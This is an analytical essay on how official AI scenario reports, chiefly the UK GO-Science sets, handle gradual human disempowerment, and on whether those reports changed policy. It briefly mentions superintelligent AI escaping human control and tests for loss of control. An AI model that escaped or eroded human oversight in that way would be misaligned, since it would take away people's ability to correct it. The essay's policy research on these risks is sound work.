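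Later evidence suggests a wider gap between tasks that are easy to check and those that are not. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from the published version. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than such trends predict.

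In November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found that capabilities were getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

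In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI writes nearly all computer code, but people keep the work that depends on judgement. Rapid progress on coding tests therefore doesn't rule out the slower futures. They would become less plausible if AI became equally good at the judgement that managers and officials are paid for.

### The limits that GO-Science acknowledges

GO-Science calls its framing "deliberately techno-political". None of the six uncertainties is about society itself, so no two scenarios differ mainly in how people respond to the same technology. For example, two countries could have the same scores even if one required doctors to keep diagnosing some patients without AI and the other let the skill fade. Loneliness, inequality and the quality of jobs appear only where the narratives discuss adoption or displacement, and policymakers who care about these issues may have to develop those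 parts themselves.

The report also assumes that more capable AI generally leads to more adoption. GO-Science accepts that law, culture or high costs could keep adoption low even if capability is high, which would also reduce displacement, but none of the scenarios explores this. No scenario combines a 1 for capability with a 5 for adoption either. In that case, firms and ministries would spend years building existing systems into everything they do, an almost purely gradual change. The report's own reasoning makes this plausible, since one of its key findings is that dependence on AI could cause significant harm without dramatic improvements in capability.

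The scenarios have two further limits, both concerning what might slow adoption. Shortages of data, energy and computing power could be a serious constraint in many futures, including some where the narratives treat them as minor. Public trust could be one of the most important factors, particularly if it led the government to intervene, but the scenarios don't cover intervention.

The lack of likelihoods causes the most difficulty for officials who have to choose between preparing for Augmented Growth and for Transformation Economy, which start from the same technology but need very different budgets. GO-Science suggests that they ask what they would need to measure to tell which future was approaching, but names no indicators. Its narratives contain several candidates, such as entry-level vacancies and the cost of AI compared with wages. The most direct would be how often managers overrule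 the AI systems they supervise. Many firms could probably get that number from their own software, but a low figure could mean either that managers had stopped checking or that they had found nothing to correct. To tell the difference, someone would have to plant errors and count how many the managers caught.

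## What scenario methods show and miss about slow change

The main reports cover some of the five dynamics much better than others. In the table, "named" means the report identifies a dynamic, and "explained" means it also gives a mechanism. "Drives" means the dynamic causes later events in a scenario or shapes the main choices in a trend report. Each rating reflects the best passage in the report, so one good paragraph can be enough for an "explained" rating.

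| Report | Loss of paid work | Delegation of decisions | Concentration of wealth and power | Skills, relationships, shared information | State's accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, 2021 | Explained | Named | Explained | Explained | Named |
| GO-Science, 2023 scenarios | Drives | Drives | Drives | Explained | Named |
| Noonan and colleagues, 2024 | Named | Absent | Drives | Named | Named |
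| OECD, ten priority risks, 2024 | Named | Named | Explained | Named | Named |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | Named | Absent | Explained | Named | Named |
| ESPAS paper on AI, 2025 | Explained | Explained | Drives | Explained | Explained |
| GO-Science, 2026 scenarios | Drives | Drives | Drives | Explained | Named |

The two British scenario sets are the only reports in which job losses or delegation drive events. This is probably an advantage of writing scenarios, because someone telling a story about 2030 must decide what causes what, while someone writing a trend report can mention a development without saying what it leads to. But no report treats the state's declining accountability as a cause of events, and only ESPAS explains how that decline might happen.

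The gaps could exist because the reports choose a single date, exclude government action, or tend to treat each factor separately, or because officials are reluctant to write about their own institutions.

### A comparison from outside government

Unofficial scenarios help to test these explanations. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (July 2025) present five scenarios with two endings each. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, the independent think tank whose scenarios ESPAS cites, and do not answer to a minister. Their scenarios proceed year by year and allow for government action. If these scenarios had captured the slow changes that official reports lack, constraints on officials would be a likely cause of the gaps.

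The Centre for Future Generations developed its AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, consulting 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, but none employed in industry. The team listed 25 factors and cut them to nine, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is a year ahead of the rest. It treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations. It then discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the others into about ten stories. The final five scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it.

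The Big AI scenario starts with a gradual change. AI systems become indispensable for planning, writing and conversation, public scepticism fades, and a few American companies come to control the technology people use to run their daily lives. Some people see progress and others "a loss of agency". In one ending, digital workers bring growth but leave human workers behind. In the other, a handful of firms become so powerful that even governments can't challenge them. In this scenario, people give up control because the product is convenient, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

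The Plateau scenario is less convincing about slow change. AI stops improving much in the late 2020s, and in the better ending, A Bright Winter, "the slower pace of change gives most people time to adapt". For example, doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses. But more time could also make people less able to adapt. A doctor who trained before AI can check its diagnosis in 2029, but a doctor in 2039 who has always worked with AI may not be able to. *The future of AI* (web version), from the Centre for Future Generations, itself argues that wide use of existing AI could change work and culture, so the optimism of A Bright Winter seems to depend on the story ending in 2029.

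### One date, several possible paths

GO-Science's scenarios also stop early, in 2030. GO-Science focused on outcomes in that year because a detailed account of each new model would soon go out of date. Readers therefore learn a lot about the state of the country in 2030 but much less about how fast it is changing.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in 2026 officials meaningfully review every decision that software recommends, and that the share they review then falls by 12 percent a year. They would review about 60 percent (0.88⁴) in 2030 and about 17 percent (0.88¹⁴) in 2040. A scenario set in 2030 would describe a country where people still check most decisions, and many readers would find that reassuring. But they couldn't tell from the scenario whether the share was still falling or had dropped to 60 percent in one bad year and stayed there because Parliament passed a law. The country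 needs to act soon if the share is still falling, but may need to do nothing more if the law is keeping it steady.

The decline also becomes harder to notice. The share falls by 12 percentage points in the first year but by only about 2 points in the fourteenth, although the rate of decline hasn't changed. An official watching the yearly drop could easily conclude that the problem was going away.

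Each GO-Science scenario does include an outlook to 2040, and the remark that people override AI "less and less" describes how things are changing as well as where they stand. But the 2030 date affects how quickly change happens in the scenarios. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most remote work only from 2029, and "large and sudden shifts in the workforce" follow by 2030. GO-Science's fullest account of people losing influence therefore takes about two years, which is hardly gradual. This may lead officials to watch for a sudden wave of layoffs when they should be watching a trend.

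A year-by-year story avoids some of this, but slow change has no obvious place in one that branches at events. The Centre for Future Generations let related scenarios share the same text until "a distinctive event happened". The two endings of Plateau separate when one company finishes an enormous training run, which disappoints in one version and succeeds in the other. A slow decline in human review has no such event at which to split the story.

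They could instead follow a few quantities from year to year. The centre did this for two technical measures, the computing power of the largest training run and the automation of AI research. It assumed that computing power would initially grow 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year, depending on the scenario, with growth slowing over time. A similar projection of human review would need only a starting share and a rate of decline. The centre says it is also working on economic and social measures.

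### Why the British state stands still

GO-Science left new British policy out of its scenarios so that departments could test their own. In its notes on the scenarios with high adoption and many job losses, it also assumes that regulation, redistribution such as a universal basic income, and public backlash have all failed to stop firms from replacing people. It says the same is true of every scenario. This assumption removes most of the corrective feedback that Jedlička considered essential.

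The exclusion also weakens a key finding, that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm "without government intervention". That may well be true, but no scenario includes intervention, so readers can't compare outcomes with and without it.

A scenario that leaves out new policy can still include change within the state. A ministry can stop replacing caseworkers and rely more on software without any minister announcing a policy. GO-Science does show other governments changing. In Take-Off, the leading American companies merge into a partnership with their government, and its AI systems make the most important military procurement decisions. China nationalises its AI industry. GO-Science was evidently able to describe a state that hands major decisions to machines, but it used a foreign state to do so.

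Departments can add their own institutions when they use the scenarios, and the health department has done so. It assumed highly capable AI and extended three of the scenarios over a longer period. It also asked whether adopting AI would build Britain's own capability or lock the health service into one company's platform. The county council faces the same problem with its software supplier on a smaller scale. The department also considered patients' experience, staff and fairness. GO-Science's summary of the exercise includes no question about how a patient would challenge a decision, though the method allows for one.

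Letting governments act in a scenario would not be enough to make it describe slow institutional change. In Decentralised Mayhem, the worse ending of Özcan and colleagues' Plateau scenario, the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers, and the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models. These are big changes in what states do, but they are all responses to a wave of cyberattacks.

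### Links between pairs, and loops that grow

GO-Science says in its glossary that axes of uncertainty should be independent of each other, but its evidence annex lists many ways they depend on each other. For example, more secure systems encourage adoption, and wider adoption allows more job losses. GO-Science lists several causes of labour displacement but never includes it among the influences on the other five uncertainties, although mass unemployment would surely affect how willingly people adopt AI.

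The Centre for Future Generations went further and dropped job loss and rapid uptake of AI from its core factors. It called both "downstream", meaning that other factors largely determine them. It wanted factors that influence one another as little as possible, so that each would add something new to the scenarios. This method produces varied futures efficiently, but it handles feedback loops badly. If job losses lead to protests, protests to new laws, and the laws to fewer job losses, each factor is both a cause and an effect, so a team that applied the centre's rule strictly would discard all three.

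Yes-or-no factors can also hide gradual change. The centre defined job loss as a rise of at least 5 percentage points in American unemployment because of AI. A 4-point rise would count as no job loss, even if it had built up over ten years and was still continuing.

A list of links also doesn't show whether a loop's total effect will be small or large. Suppose the county council hands 10 more of every 100 decisions to software. Its clerks get less practice, so managers trust them less and hand over another 3. Those 3 lead to another 0.9. If each round is 0.3 times the one before, the total settles at 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14 decisions. If each round were 0.9 times the one before, the total would be 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, which is every decision the council makes. A diagram of the links would look the same in both cases, with one arrow from delegation to loss of skill and another back.

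Authors who use separate axes can still describe feedback loops. GO-Science describes AI systems that help to build better AI systems, with each cycle faster than the last. It also covers the loop between job losses and weak spending, and an opposite one in which lower prices increase demand and create jobs. Engineers and economists already have theories of these loops that an author can borrow. Political loops are largely missing. People who lose bargaining power may become less able to defend what they have left, or they may see the danger early and organise while they still can. It's understandable that officials left these effects out, because nobody has measured the strength of either one for AI, but the disempowerment hypothesis depends on which is stronger.

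### Do officials avoid describing their own institutions?

Civil servants may be reluctant to write about a future in which their own departments stop answering to the public, because ministers and senior colleagues may read the drafts. Tulsi Gabbard's closure of the Strategic Futures Group showed that analysts can have their unit shut down when a draft displeases the government. However, that dispute seems to have been about climate change, and it came after most of the reports in the table.

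The idea fits the table, in which accountability is the weakest column. It also fits GO-Science's choice to describe delegation by the American state rather than the British one. But both facts have other explanations. A 2030 horizon leaves little time for a government to stop needing its citizens, and a rule against new British policy makes it harder to write about the British state.

Some officials have also been frank, in passages that people determined to protect their institutions would probably have left out. GO-Science lists "reduced accountability from automated decision-making" among the disruptions AI is likely to bring. It also wrote in its outlook for Transformation Economy that people would probably become increasingly disempowered. ESPAS warned that elected bodies would find it harder to check how officials reach decisions.

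The unofficial scenarios are more evidence against the idea that government reports avoid the subject to protect their departments. Özcan and colleagues had no department to protect, yet in both endings of Big AI the danger comes from companies. In Silicon Blackmail, governments lose power to firms, which is different from citizens losing power over their governments. Writers outside government may overlook the subject too, because a company that dominates a market is a more familiar threat.

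The idea that officials were reticent is therefore still a conjecture. Earlier drafts could help test it by showing whether reviewers removed passages about unaccountable ministries. For now, the habit of treating factors separately seems a better explanation, because it is the only constraint the think tank shared with the officials. But this is only one comparison, and the think tank also wrote for policymakers and consulted some of the same experts.

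### What a report on accumulating risk would contain

Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative AI risk. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system that escapes human control. An accumulative risk grows out of many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption. These harms weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

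Official scenarios usually show how bad a shock would be at one date. To study accumulative risk, scenario writers would have to apply the same shock at several dates and compare the results. GO-Science already recommends testing plans against shocks, including the failure of a policy that everyone expects to work, so repeating the test at different dates would be a modest extension of its method.

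Suppose the county council's software fails for three weeks, and that a resident wants to contest a wrong decision in an ordinary week when everything works.

| Year | Clerks who can decide a claim without software | Three-week failure | Resident contests a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 12 | Clerks pay all urgent claims by hand | A clerk reads the file and often corrects it |
| 2034 | 4 | Urgent claims wait a week or more | A clerk reads the file but nearly always defers to the software |
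| 2040 | 0 | Nobody receives a payment until the software works again | The software reviews its own decision |

The failure is the same in all three years, but its consequences get much worse. This is what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. The last column covers the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which does not require the software to fail. A report that tested only shocks would miss this possibility, so its writers would also have to ask, for each date, whether people could still change an outcome they disliked and how hard it would be for them to take the work back.

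A fuller report would apply the same questions to the state. It could estimate what share of tax revenue would come from wages in 2028, 2034 and 2040, and describe how a government would respond to a general strike at each date. It would need to include forces that slow the change, such as unions, courts and voters, and explain what would strengthen or weaken them. Otherwise it would repeat the mistake that Jedlička found in Kasirzadeh's own scenario.

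The main objection to projections to 2040 is that they are mostly guesswork, but they can still be useful to officials who don't know the exact rate of change. In the earlier illustration, human review fell by 12 percent a year. About 31 percent of it would remain in 2040 if the true rate were 8 percent, and about 9 percent if it were 16 percent. These figures are too uncertain for a budget, but less than a third remains in each case. The projection would fail if the decline stopped or reversed, so authors should spend more effort on what might stop it than on the precise rate.

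The scenarios' brevity is a more practical problem. GO-Science kept them short so that busy officials would use them, and each one concentrates on the most pressing issues. A team could keep the five short scenarios and add an annex that follows one public service across several dates.

### Why agreement between reports proves little

The reports agree on a good deal. Several expect a few companies to dominate advanced AI and office work to change first. Because their sources overlap considerably, this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reports were independent.

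GO-Science cites the OECD's working paper on AI trajectories and the International AI Safety Report 2026 in its new scenarios. The OECD says its paper contributed to that report. Hamish Hobbs, the paper's first author, and Francesca Rossi, of the OECD's expert group, were among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the British scenarios.

The unofficial scenarios come from the same network of people. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, thanks Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, another author of the OECD paper, for individual contributions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence advised both the think tank and GO-Science. Daan Juijn co-wrote the think tank's scenarios and *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*. The teams also use measurements from the same source, METR. The OECD paper and the British scenarios both rely on its task-length figures,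 and the think tank used another METR test to describe the automation of AI research.

The Centre for Future Generations also wrote that Britain's first scenarios "further validated" its choice of morphological analysis. The British team had found the method suitable too, but neither team had compared its scenarios with what later happened, so the method remained untested.

A standard formula shows how much overlap can matter. If several reports have errors of similar size, and every pair of errors has a correlation r, then n reports together provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Five reports with a correlation of 0.6 equal 5 / 3.4, or about one and a half, independent reports. Nobody has measured the correlation between these reports, so 0.6 is only an illustration. The correlation is probably higher for claims about AI's abilities, where the teams rely on the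 same few tests, than for claims about jobs or democracy.

The overlap has advantages. Few people know this subject well, and the experts involved may be right. A reviewer who has worked on one set of scenarios may also notice mistakes in the next, and shared measurements make the reports easier to compare.

Disagreement between teams that share advisers is more informative than agreement, because common sources can't explain it. GO-Science treats labour displacement as a separate uncertainty, while the Centre for Future Generations removed job loss from its list because it saw job loss as a consequence of what AI can do. In GO-Science's scenarios, two countries with equally capable AI can have very different levels of unemployment. If the Centre for Future Generations is right, that difference should be small. Researchers could begin to test this now by comparing employment in countries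 that have different labour laws but whose firms have access to the same AI systems.

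## Whether the reports changed policy

A claim that a report influenced policy can mean anything from a mention in a speech to a law that changed people's lives. Evidence for such a claim has four levels. At the first, someone outside the team noticed the report. At the second, officials used it in an exercise such as a stress test. At the third, they made a different decision because of it, and at the fourth, that decision changed an outcome. The example of the invented county council shows what each level would require.

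| Level | What happens in the county | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | A councillor mentions the four futures in a debate | Minutes of the debate |
| Used | Managers test the plan to close every benefits office against the four futures | A record of the workshop |
| Changed a decision | The council keeps one staffed office per town, though it had planned to close them all | The plans from before and after the workshop, and the reason for the change |
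| Changed an outcome | In 2038, residents get wrong decisions corrected that would otherwise have stood | A comparison with similar counties that closed their offices |

Checking the minutes takes an afternoon, but the comparison would take years and require otherwise very similar counties with different offices. A report can also change a decision without being cited, for example if an official reads it and alters a draft without saying why.

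### Why a changed decision is hard to prove

The most relevant evaluation is *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), which GO-Science commissioned from the School of International Futures. It compares eight countries, including Finland, Singapore and the United States, using interviews, published research and a workshop with more than 30 practitioners. The School looked for evidence that foresight affects policy. Its interviews suggested that policymakers value the work, but showing that a particular exercise had caused a particular change was much harder.

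The reports' influence on policy is hard to trace, partly because the benefits of long-term thinking appear well after the exercise is over. Scenarios also tend to drop out of the record. One workshop participant said that "the recommendations live on, the scenarios fall aside". A minister could announce a retraining scheme in 2028 without knowing that an official first proposed it after a stress test against the Transformation Economy scenario. By then, unions and think tanks would probably have proposed retraining too, so even a complete record might not show whose proposal mattered.

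The School of International Futures had little earlier research to build on, and most existing case studies covered single projects or units. It cites Singapore as a success because the country has one of the oldest government foresight programmes and recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than others. But Singapore differs from other countries in many ways that could explain its quick recovery. The School also cites research suggesting that companies with mature foresight later grow more, though well-run companies may be good at both foresight and growth.

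The School and GO-Science chose the eight countries partly for how much foresight already seemed to influence policy there, so the study can describe what apparently successful systems have in common but can't show that those features caused the success. Both organisations also had reason to welcome proof that foresight works, since one sells foresight and the other produces it. This makes the School's admission about causal links more credible.

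Covid-19 provided clearer evidence that foresight can fail to change policy. Many foresight and planning exercises had included pandemics, but governments did not keep paying attention to the warnings or change enough decisions in response.

The people the School of International Futures consulted said the obstacles to acting on foresight were short-term political pressure, unfamiliar kinds of evidence, departments that look after only their own subjects, and a preference for assuming that past trends will continue. These obstacles are probably greater for gradual change than for a pandemic. A minister who wants benefit clerks to stay practised at their work has to pay their wages now, but the loss this prevents may not be visible for ten years, and no single department is responsible for it.

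The influence of foresight reports should be easier to trace in some countries. In Finland, the civil service writes a report on the future every parliamentary term, and a committee of 17 members of parliament responds to it. In Singapore, a unit under the finance ministry is responsible for building foresight into ministries' budgets. An outsider could compare Finland's report with the committee's response, or a Singaporean ministry's budget with its previous one. The School found few foresight bodies in legislatures and even fewer in audit offices. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, set up a foresight centre in 2018, but the centre's stated purpose is to analyse emerging issues, not to check whether agencies acted on earlier reports.

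### The summit papers of 2023

The Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios to feed into the Bletchley Park summit. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* acknowledges that the team worked so fast that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives.

GO-Science wrote its scenarios for the summit, so they can't have caused it, and a House of Lords committee had already proposed a summit on the ethics of AI in 2018. The scenarios may not have led to the AI Safety Institute (now AISI) either. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) argues that the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 strengthened fears that Britain's light-touch approach to AI was inadequate, and that the government responded by hosting the summit and setting up the institute. ChatGPT may have prompted both the scenarios and the institute.

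Britain did not regulate the development of frontier AI. The government elected in 2024 promised to do so, but Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not kept the promise by July 2025. A year later, at the Business and Trade Committee's hearing *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, pointed out that AISI still had no legal power to make companies submit their models for testing before release. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the science department, replied that the leading American companies gave AISI access anyway. He did not rule out a law, but saw no clear reason to replace an arrangement that worked.

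### What ministers said about the 2026 scenarios

GO-Science says that officials have used its first scenarios "widely across government" and that the scenarios remain in regular demand. GO-Science is reporting on the use of its own work, and it doesn't say how many exercises took place or give details for more than one department. The claim is still plausible, because thirteen departments and bodies sent people to the workshops for the new set, which they might not have done if they had ignored the first.

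Global Government Forum covered the new scenarios about three weeks after publication, and the next day MPs asked ministers about them at the July hearing. Maynard read out the finding that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention" and asked what a proportionate response would be.

According to the Business and Trade Committee's transcript, Narayan replied that the existential scenario was "pretty low-probability" but that he took it seriously because its impact would be so great. GO-Science had assigned no probabilities, so his estimate must have come from somewhere else. He said Britain should test models for dangers such as loss of control, invest more in AI and make society more resilient. AISI had been testing models since well before the scenarios came out, so on testing, at least, Narayan was defending existing policy rather than announcing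 a change.

His answer also narrowed the warning, which GO-Science lists among the findings that recur in most or all of its futures. GO-Science includes people's dependence on AI among the possible causes of harm, but nobody mentioned dependence in the exchange, which dealt with dangerous models, cyberattacks and weapons.

Another MP, Justin Madders, asked whether the government favoured one of the five scenarios and whether its approach to regulation would depend on which one it was aiming for. The business minister Blair McDougall talked about encouraging investment and left AI regulation to Narayan. Madders moved on to a different minister before Narayan could reply, so nobody said whether the scenarios would affect regulation. The hearing took place only 23 days after publication, so it is weak evidence about their eventual influence.

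### The health department's exercise

The Department of Health and Social Care's exercise is the best-documented use of the scenarios. GO-Science published the department's account of the exercise in the same report as the new scenarios, so the department must have used them before they were published.

The department assumed from the start that AI would become highly capable. It thought the important questions were how the health and care system would deploy and govern such AI, and how much of the value Britain would keep. It reinterpreted four of the other uncertainties (access, security, adoption and global cooperation) for healthcare. Access, for example, now meant whether the system could deploy AI on a large scale and whom it would then depend on. The four did not include labour displacement, which GO-Science had just made a separate uncertainty, but the department did examine the effects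 on staff in each future.

It then chose the three futures with the most capable AI, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended them further into the future. This choice follows from its starting assumption but leaves out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, where AI still needs people to step in occasionally. A hospital whose doctors had lost their skills might suffer most in those two futures, because it would still need those skills.

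In the last phase, the department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and people from the AI industry. Interviewers asked whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and threats each one held for health and care. Analysts anonymised the transcripts, sorted the answers by theme and used them to refine the scenarios. The account mentions no policy that changed as a result.

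Stotles' *DHSC:FGO:AI Futures deep dive*, a copy of a contract notice on a procurement website, records a £50,000 award to the consultancy Frazer-Nash for what appears to be the same project. Besides better scenarios, the department wanted the project to define "2-3 actions" that would help it use advanced AI and make the health system more resilient. According to the notice, decisions made in the next 12 to 18 months would have lasting effects.

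If the department publishes those actions, outsiders can compare them with its earlier plans. But an action to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities would be weak evidence that the scenarios had changed anyone's mind, because the notice already required the contractor to look for gaps in those capabilities. An action that nobody had in mind at the start would be stronger evidence.

### What the lack of a documented decision means

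No published account discussed here documents a decision that changed because of the British scenarios. This is strong evidence that the scenarios changed no decisions only if such a change would probably have left a public trace.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 40 percent estimate that the scenarios changed at least one decision. If officials would disclose such a change one time in five, a thorough search that finds nothing lowers the estimate to (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6), or about 35 percent. If they would disclose it nine times in ten, the estimate falls to (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6), or about 6 percent.

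Most policy decisions are probably closer to the 35 percent case, since officials' advice to ministers usually stays confidential. A lack of evidence that the scenarios influenced a decision is therefore only weak evidence that they didn't. Laws are different because Parliament publishes them. If there is no law on frontier AI, the scenarios didn't produce one, though they may have influenced a draft that ministers dropped.

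Departments could produce better evidence with little effort by having officials write down which option they prefer, and why, before and after a stress test. Comparing the two notes would show whether the exercise had changed the officials' thinking, but not whether any new choice was better.

### The OECD, the EU and the United States

The OECD says that its scenarios, by Hobbs and colleagues, contributed "empirical foresight" to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026. Yoshua Bengio had presented a draft of an earlier edition of that report to the OECD's expert group in 2024. If the OECD is right, one group of experts used another's work, but that doesn't show that a government made a decision because of it. The OECD's short description doesn't identify the passages that drew on the scenarios, so checking the claim would require finding those passages and asking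 the people who wrote them what they would have written without the scenarios.

The OECD paper also reached officials who plan health services, though indirectly. GO-Science cited it in its 2026 scenarios, which the health department then adapted. The paper was written to explore how capable AI might become, and its four scenarios differ on that point, but the health department decided to assume that AI would be highly capable.

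In the EU, a good place to start looking for effects is Margrethe Vestager's request for advice on AI in science, which shows that a senior politician wanted an answer. The influence of ESPAS is harder to trace because its 2024 report presented strategic choices to the EU's new leaders as questions, and almost any later policy on technological sovereignty would count as a response to the one on that subject. The European Economic and Social Committee's opinion on the Commission's 2025 foresight report shows that another EU body noticed it. Stronger evidence would be an impact assessment, the study the Commission prepares before it proposes a major law, in which the Commission rejected an option because it failed in one of several futures.

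The obvious place to look for the influence of Global Trends is the US national security strategies, since the National Intelligence Council timed its reports for the officials who draft them. The best evidence would be a distinctive idea that appeared in a strategy only after the council had published it, such as the "disequilibrium" between what people demand and what governments deliver. Shared themes such as rivalry with China would be weaker evidence, because the analysts and the drafters could draw on the same intelligence. The closure of the Strategic Futures Group does at least show that the director's staff read the 2025 draft and thought it mattered enough to stop.

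How far Brussels and Washington took up the reports remains an open question, because this comparison does not cover the Commission's impact assessments or the text of the American strategies.

### Measures aimed at gradual change

Britain has taken several steps that address gradual change rather than misuse or accidents, but nothing in the public record links any of them to a foresight report.

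The Chronic Risks Analysis is the report most firmly built into official routine, because departments must use it whenever they update the risk register. Anyone can compare successive registers to see its effect. But officials can also cite such a document as a reason to leave things as they are, as a minister seemed to do when an MP asked about adding loss-of-control scenarios to the register.

The UK government's research on AI and work is a more direct response to gradual change. In January 2026 the government launched an AI and the Future of Work Unit, supported by a panel from business and trade unions, to advise it on when new policies were needed. The government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published that month, says there was not enough evidence to answer many of the questions that matter most for policy.

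The assessment relies on labour-market studies. In one, British job advertisements fell between 2022 and 2025 by 38 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21 percent in those with low exposure. The assessment also cites Danish research that found no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours, and American researchers who think higher interest rates may better explain the fall in hiring. None of its 21 footnotes cites GO-Science's scenarios. Both documents use METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, but a shared source doesn't show that one influenced the other. Officials with this evidence had reason to set up the unit even if they had never read AI Disrupts the Workforce.

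The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research organisation, suggests a different origin in *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026). It points out that the Pissarides Review, a three-year research programme it hosted, recommended a Future of Work Unit in January 2025. The government created one a year later, and the programme's former director joined its expert panel. IFOW has an interest in claiming credit, and the government followed the recommendation only in part, putting the unit in the science department rather than at the centre of government. Even so, the decision is much closer to the review's proposal than to GO-Science's general advice to prepare for a permanent fall in the number of jobs.

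The AI Economics Institute, run jointly by the Treasury and the science department, has since absorbed the unit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), published on 8 June, justifies the institute as a needed source of evidence on productivity, jobs and growth, and does not mention the scenarios. A week later, GO-Science still called the institute "forthcoming", so the two teams may not have coordinated closely.

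The AI Economics Institute plans to combine economic models with the scenario work of GO-Science and AISI, according to its prospectus. It will study how AI divides income between workers and owners of capital, whether a few firms take most of the profits, and what could happen to the public finances. These questions cover the economic side of gradual disempowerment well, but the prospectus has none about officials who stop overruling software or a state that comes to need its citizens less. The institute also cannot set policy, so even if the scenarios influence its models, a department would have to act on the results before any decision changed.

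One measure does concern delegation. On the day of the July hearing, the government opened a consultation on the technology employers use to monitor workers or make decisions about them, with options ranging from statutory guidance to regulation. Kate Dearden, the minister responsible for employment rights, told the Business and Trade Committee that the government wanted to learn how employers use such tools now and whether they involve workers in the decision. She did not present the consultation as a response to the scenarios. Ministers may well find evidence of current practice more persuasive than a scenario set in 2030, but that evidence will reveal a problem only after employers have come to rely on the tools.
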